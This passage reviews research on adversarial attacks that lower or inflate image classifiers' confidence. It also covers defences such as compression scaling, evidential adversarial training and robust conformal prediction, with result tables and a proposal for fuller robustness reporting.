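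Temperature scaling is the standard way to recalibrate a network. It divides every logit by one constant, chosen using clean images. On CIFAR-100, this gave an expected calibration error of 0.034 before the attack, but it couldn't undo the attack. If two labels tie for the highest logit, they still tie after the division, so the confidence is still at most one half.

Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling for these attacks, assuming that an accurate classifier should usually be confident. The method divides the confidence scale into bins and maps each bin to a narrower, higher range. For example, scores between 0.4 and 0.6 might move to between 0.88 and 0.92, so that 0.5 becomes 0.90.

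The low ECE makes this defence look more useful than it is. If the new ranges keep the old order, wrong answers that ranked above right ones still do, so the risk-coverage curve doesn't change. The ECE falls because the scores move closer to the classifier's usual accuracy. An operator with a fixed threshold would get fewer needless referrals after an underconfidence attack, but would still accept the confident mistakes.

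The method in the fifth row, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, is meant to mislead query-based attackers by changing the scores that the system returns. This test used a query-based attack, so the result doesn't show how well the method works against someone who has the model's weights or uses a surrogate model.

Obadinma and colleagues also tested three networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers that resist misclassification. On CIFAR-100, the networks' expected calibration error (ECE) was low after the attack, between 0.209 and 0.248. But although they resisted misclassification, they were already poorly calibrated on ordinary images before the attack, with an ECE between 0.137 and 0.190.

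A defence can even turn an attack that only lowers confidence into one that causes misclassification. Obadinma and colleagues averaged the outputs of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, then tested the pair on images that PGD had altered to lower the transformer's confidence without changing its predicted labels. The pair's mean confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.637, but its ECE was only 0.048. Accuracy can't differ from mean confidence by more than the ECE, so the pair classified at most 69% of these images correctly, compared with at least 89% before the attack.

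### Fewer errors, worse warnings

When an attack causes an error, a low confidence score can still lead the system to refer the image to a person. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) examined whether adversarially trained networks have low confidence when they make such errors. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with six existing methods and attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard suite of misclassification attacks, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

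Their main measure, the AUGRC, is the percentage of all pictures that the system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every level of coverage. Lower is better. Each figure below is an average over four ways of varying the training pictures:

| Training method | Accuracy, clean and attacked averaged | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, attacked | AUGRC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 68.05% | 3.2 | 12.5 | 7.85 |
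| IKL-AT | 69.90% | 4.2 | 11.8 | 8.00 |
| EV-AT | 71.84% | 2.5 | 10.6 | 6.52 |

IKL-AT, a 2024 method, trains the network to give similar outputs for clean and attacked images. It was more accurate than plain adversarial training, but its average AUGRC was slightly worse. Sournac and colleagues take this as evidence that a network can become harder to fool while getting worse at ranking uncertain cases.

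IKL-AT's worse average AUGRC comes entirely from clean pictures. Under attack, its AUGRC is better, but only because it makes fewer errors. With an error rate of $e$, a perfect ranking would give an AUGRC of $e^2/2$, which under attack is 11.7% for plain adversarial training and 9.8% for IKL-AT. Plain adversarial training was 0.8 points from its perfect score, while IKL-AT was 2.1 points from its own. The finding holds, though the AUGRC alone doesn't show it for attacked pictures.

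These results don't cover attacks on confidence. Standard AutoAttack returns the original picture if all its attacks fail, so correct answers in these tests normally keep the confidence they had on clean pictures. An attacker using ACE would lower that confidence.

EV-AT, or evidential adversarial training, is Sournac and colleagues' own method. The network gives each label a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$, and the label's probability is

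$$p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j \alpha_j}, \qquad \alpha_k = e_k + 1$$

With three labels and evidence of 7, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 73%, 18% and 9%. With a tenth of that evidence, they are 45%, 29% and 26%, so weak evidence automatically lowers the confidence. During training, the attacker looks for the change that most distorts $\log \alpha_k$, and the loss penalises the distortion.

A short lemma explains this choice by showing that if no $\log \alpha_k$ moves by more than $\rho$, no probability can change by more than a factor of $e^{2\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.1$, a confidence of 0.90 can't fall below about 0.74. A defence that kept $\rho$ this small would limit both confidence reduction and misclassification. But training only encourages small changes and doesn't guarantee them for new images.

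EV-AT had the best average accuracy and AUGRC of all the methods tested, but its special attack contributed little. When Sournac and colleagues replaced it with the ordinary cross-entropy attack in one setting, accuracy fell from 71.51% to 71.26% and AUGRC improved from 6.67 to 6.38. As in Obadinma and colleagues' experiment, training against a special attack on confidence had no clear advantage over training against ordinary misclassification. Sournac and colleagues evaluated EV-AT only with misclassification attacks, so its resistance to ACE is unknown.

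### Smaller sets of possible answers

A defence for conformal prediction has to keep the returned set small and maintain coverage, meaning that the set contains the true label as often as promised.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attack the calibration images so that the threshold allows for later attacks. They tested an ordinarily trained vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with a coverage target of 90% and a calibration budget of 8/255. Coverage was 93.0% against attacks with a budget of 2/255, 89.3% at 8/255 and 85.2% at 14/255. An operator who guesses the attacker's budget roughly right therefore gets roughly the target coverage, but the prediction sets contained about eight of the ten possible labels.

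Adversarial training made them much smaller. The calibration budget in this table is again 8/255:

| Training budget | Average set size, attack at 8/255 | Coverage, attack at 8/255 | Coverage, attack at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.97 | 89.3% | 93.0% |
| 4/255 | 4.38 | 90.7% | 93.6% |
| 8/255 | 2.71 | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| 12/255 | 1.11 | 90.0% | 70.7% |
| 16/255 | 1.46 | 90.3% | 67.1% |

The last two rows have the smallest sets, but these results look like an artefact. Coverage is about 20 points lower at 2/255 than at 8/255, although a weaker attack should do less harm. Qian and Xing used a single gradient-sign step for both training and testing. The network may have learned to recognise the pattern that this step leaves in a picture, which would not help against other attacks.

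Bao and colleagues got a very different result with a ResNet34 that was also trained on single-step attacks. Under a single-step attack at 8/255, it returned an average of 6.61 labels for CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 2.71 for Qian and Xing's transformer. The network designs and training schedules differ, so comparing the two papers doesn't show what caused the difference.

The type of adversarial training also matters. These are Bao and colleagues' average set sizes on CIFAR-10, on clean pictures and under OPSA, their attack that enlarges the sets:

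| Training method | Clean | OPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step attacks | 2.00 | 7.29 |
| PGD | 4.15 | 4.50 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 4.02 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.40 |
| OPSA-AT | 1.24 | 3.11 |

OPSA-AT trains on images generated by OPSA and adds the size of the prediction set to the loss. It uses part of each batch to set the threshold and the rest to adjust the weights. On CIFAR-10 it also gave the smallest sets under PGD, so training for one goal helped against another. On CIFAR-100 the advantage nearly disappeared. Its sets averaged 32.07 labels under OPSA, compared with 32.30 for TRADES, and were larger than TRADES's under ten-step PGD.

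Bao and colleagues did not include an ordinarily trained network in their comparison, so it can't confirm Qian and Xing's claim that adversarial training shrinks prediction sets. Liu and colleagues (2024) had already modified adversarial training to penalise uncertain outputs and so get smaller sets. The results suggest that adversarial training can shrink prediction sets under attack, but that an operator can't predict their size just from knowing that a network was adversarially trained.

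Other methods are designed to guarantee coverage under attack. Gendler and colleagues (2022) combine conformal prediction with randomized smoothing, and their guarantee applies to changes of limited L2 size. In preliminary trials on CIFAR-100, Qian and Xing found that the method did not maintain its coverage under an L-infinity attack of 8/255. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because such an attack on a 32-by-32 colour image can have an L2 size of up to 1.7, which may exceed the guarantee's limit.

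### What a robustness score covers

Robustness scores for image classifiers often come from AutoAttack. The suite runs four attacks in turn:

1. a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes and raises the loss on the true label;
2. the same method aimed at each of the nine likeliest wrong labels, one after another;
3. an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, again aimed at those nine labels;
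4. Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's scores.

Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly both before any attack and after every attack.

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are targeted, but any wrong label counts as a success, so the score measures untargeted robustness. The targeted attacks try nine target labels for each image, which is every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but less than 1% of the wrong labels on ImageNet.

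Suppose AutoAttack measures a network's robust accuracy at 56%. AutoAttack is a search and can miss attacks, so the true figure may be lower. If it missed none, no attacker with the same budget could force a chosen wrong label on those 56% of pictures. For the other 44%, the score doesn't show whether an attacker could force any label or only the nearest one. It also doesn't show how far an attack can lower the network's confidence on the robust pictures. Two networks could both score 56% even if attacks can lower confidence on those pictures to 51% in one network but only to 80% in the other.

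A report that covers every payload would need a separate measurement for each:

| Payload | What to report |
|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | The share of correct answers that an attacker can push below the system's threshold without changing the label |
| Overconfidence | The share of wrong answers that an attacker can push above the threshold |
| Untargeted misclassification | Robust accuracy, and how often the wrong label is accepted |
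| Targeted misclassification | The success rate for the easiest, a random and the hardest target |

All four measurements should use the same network, norm, budget and attacker access, with an attack designed for each goal and adapted to the defence. The report should also give the ECE and accuracy on clean images, because a defence can lower either one even without an attack. If the system returns sets of labels, the tester should state their average size and whether the calibration images were clean. None of the defence experiments described here reports all four measurements for a single network.
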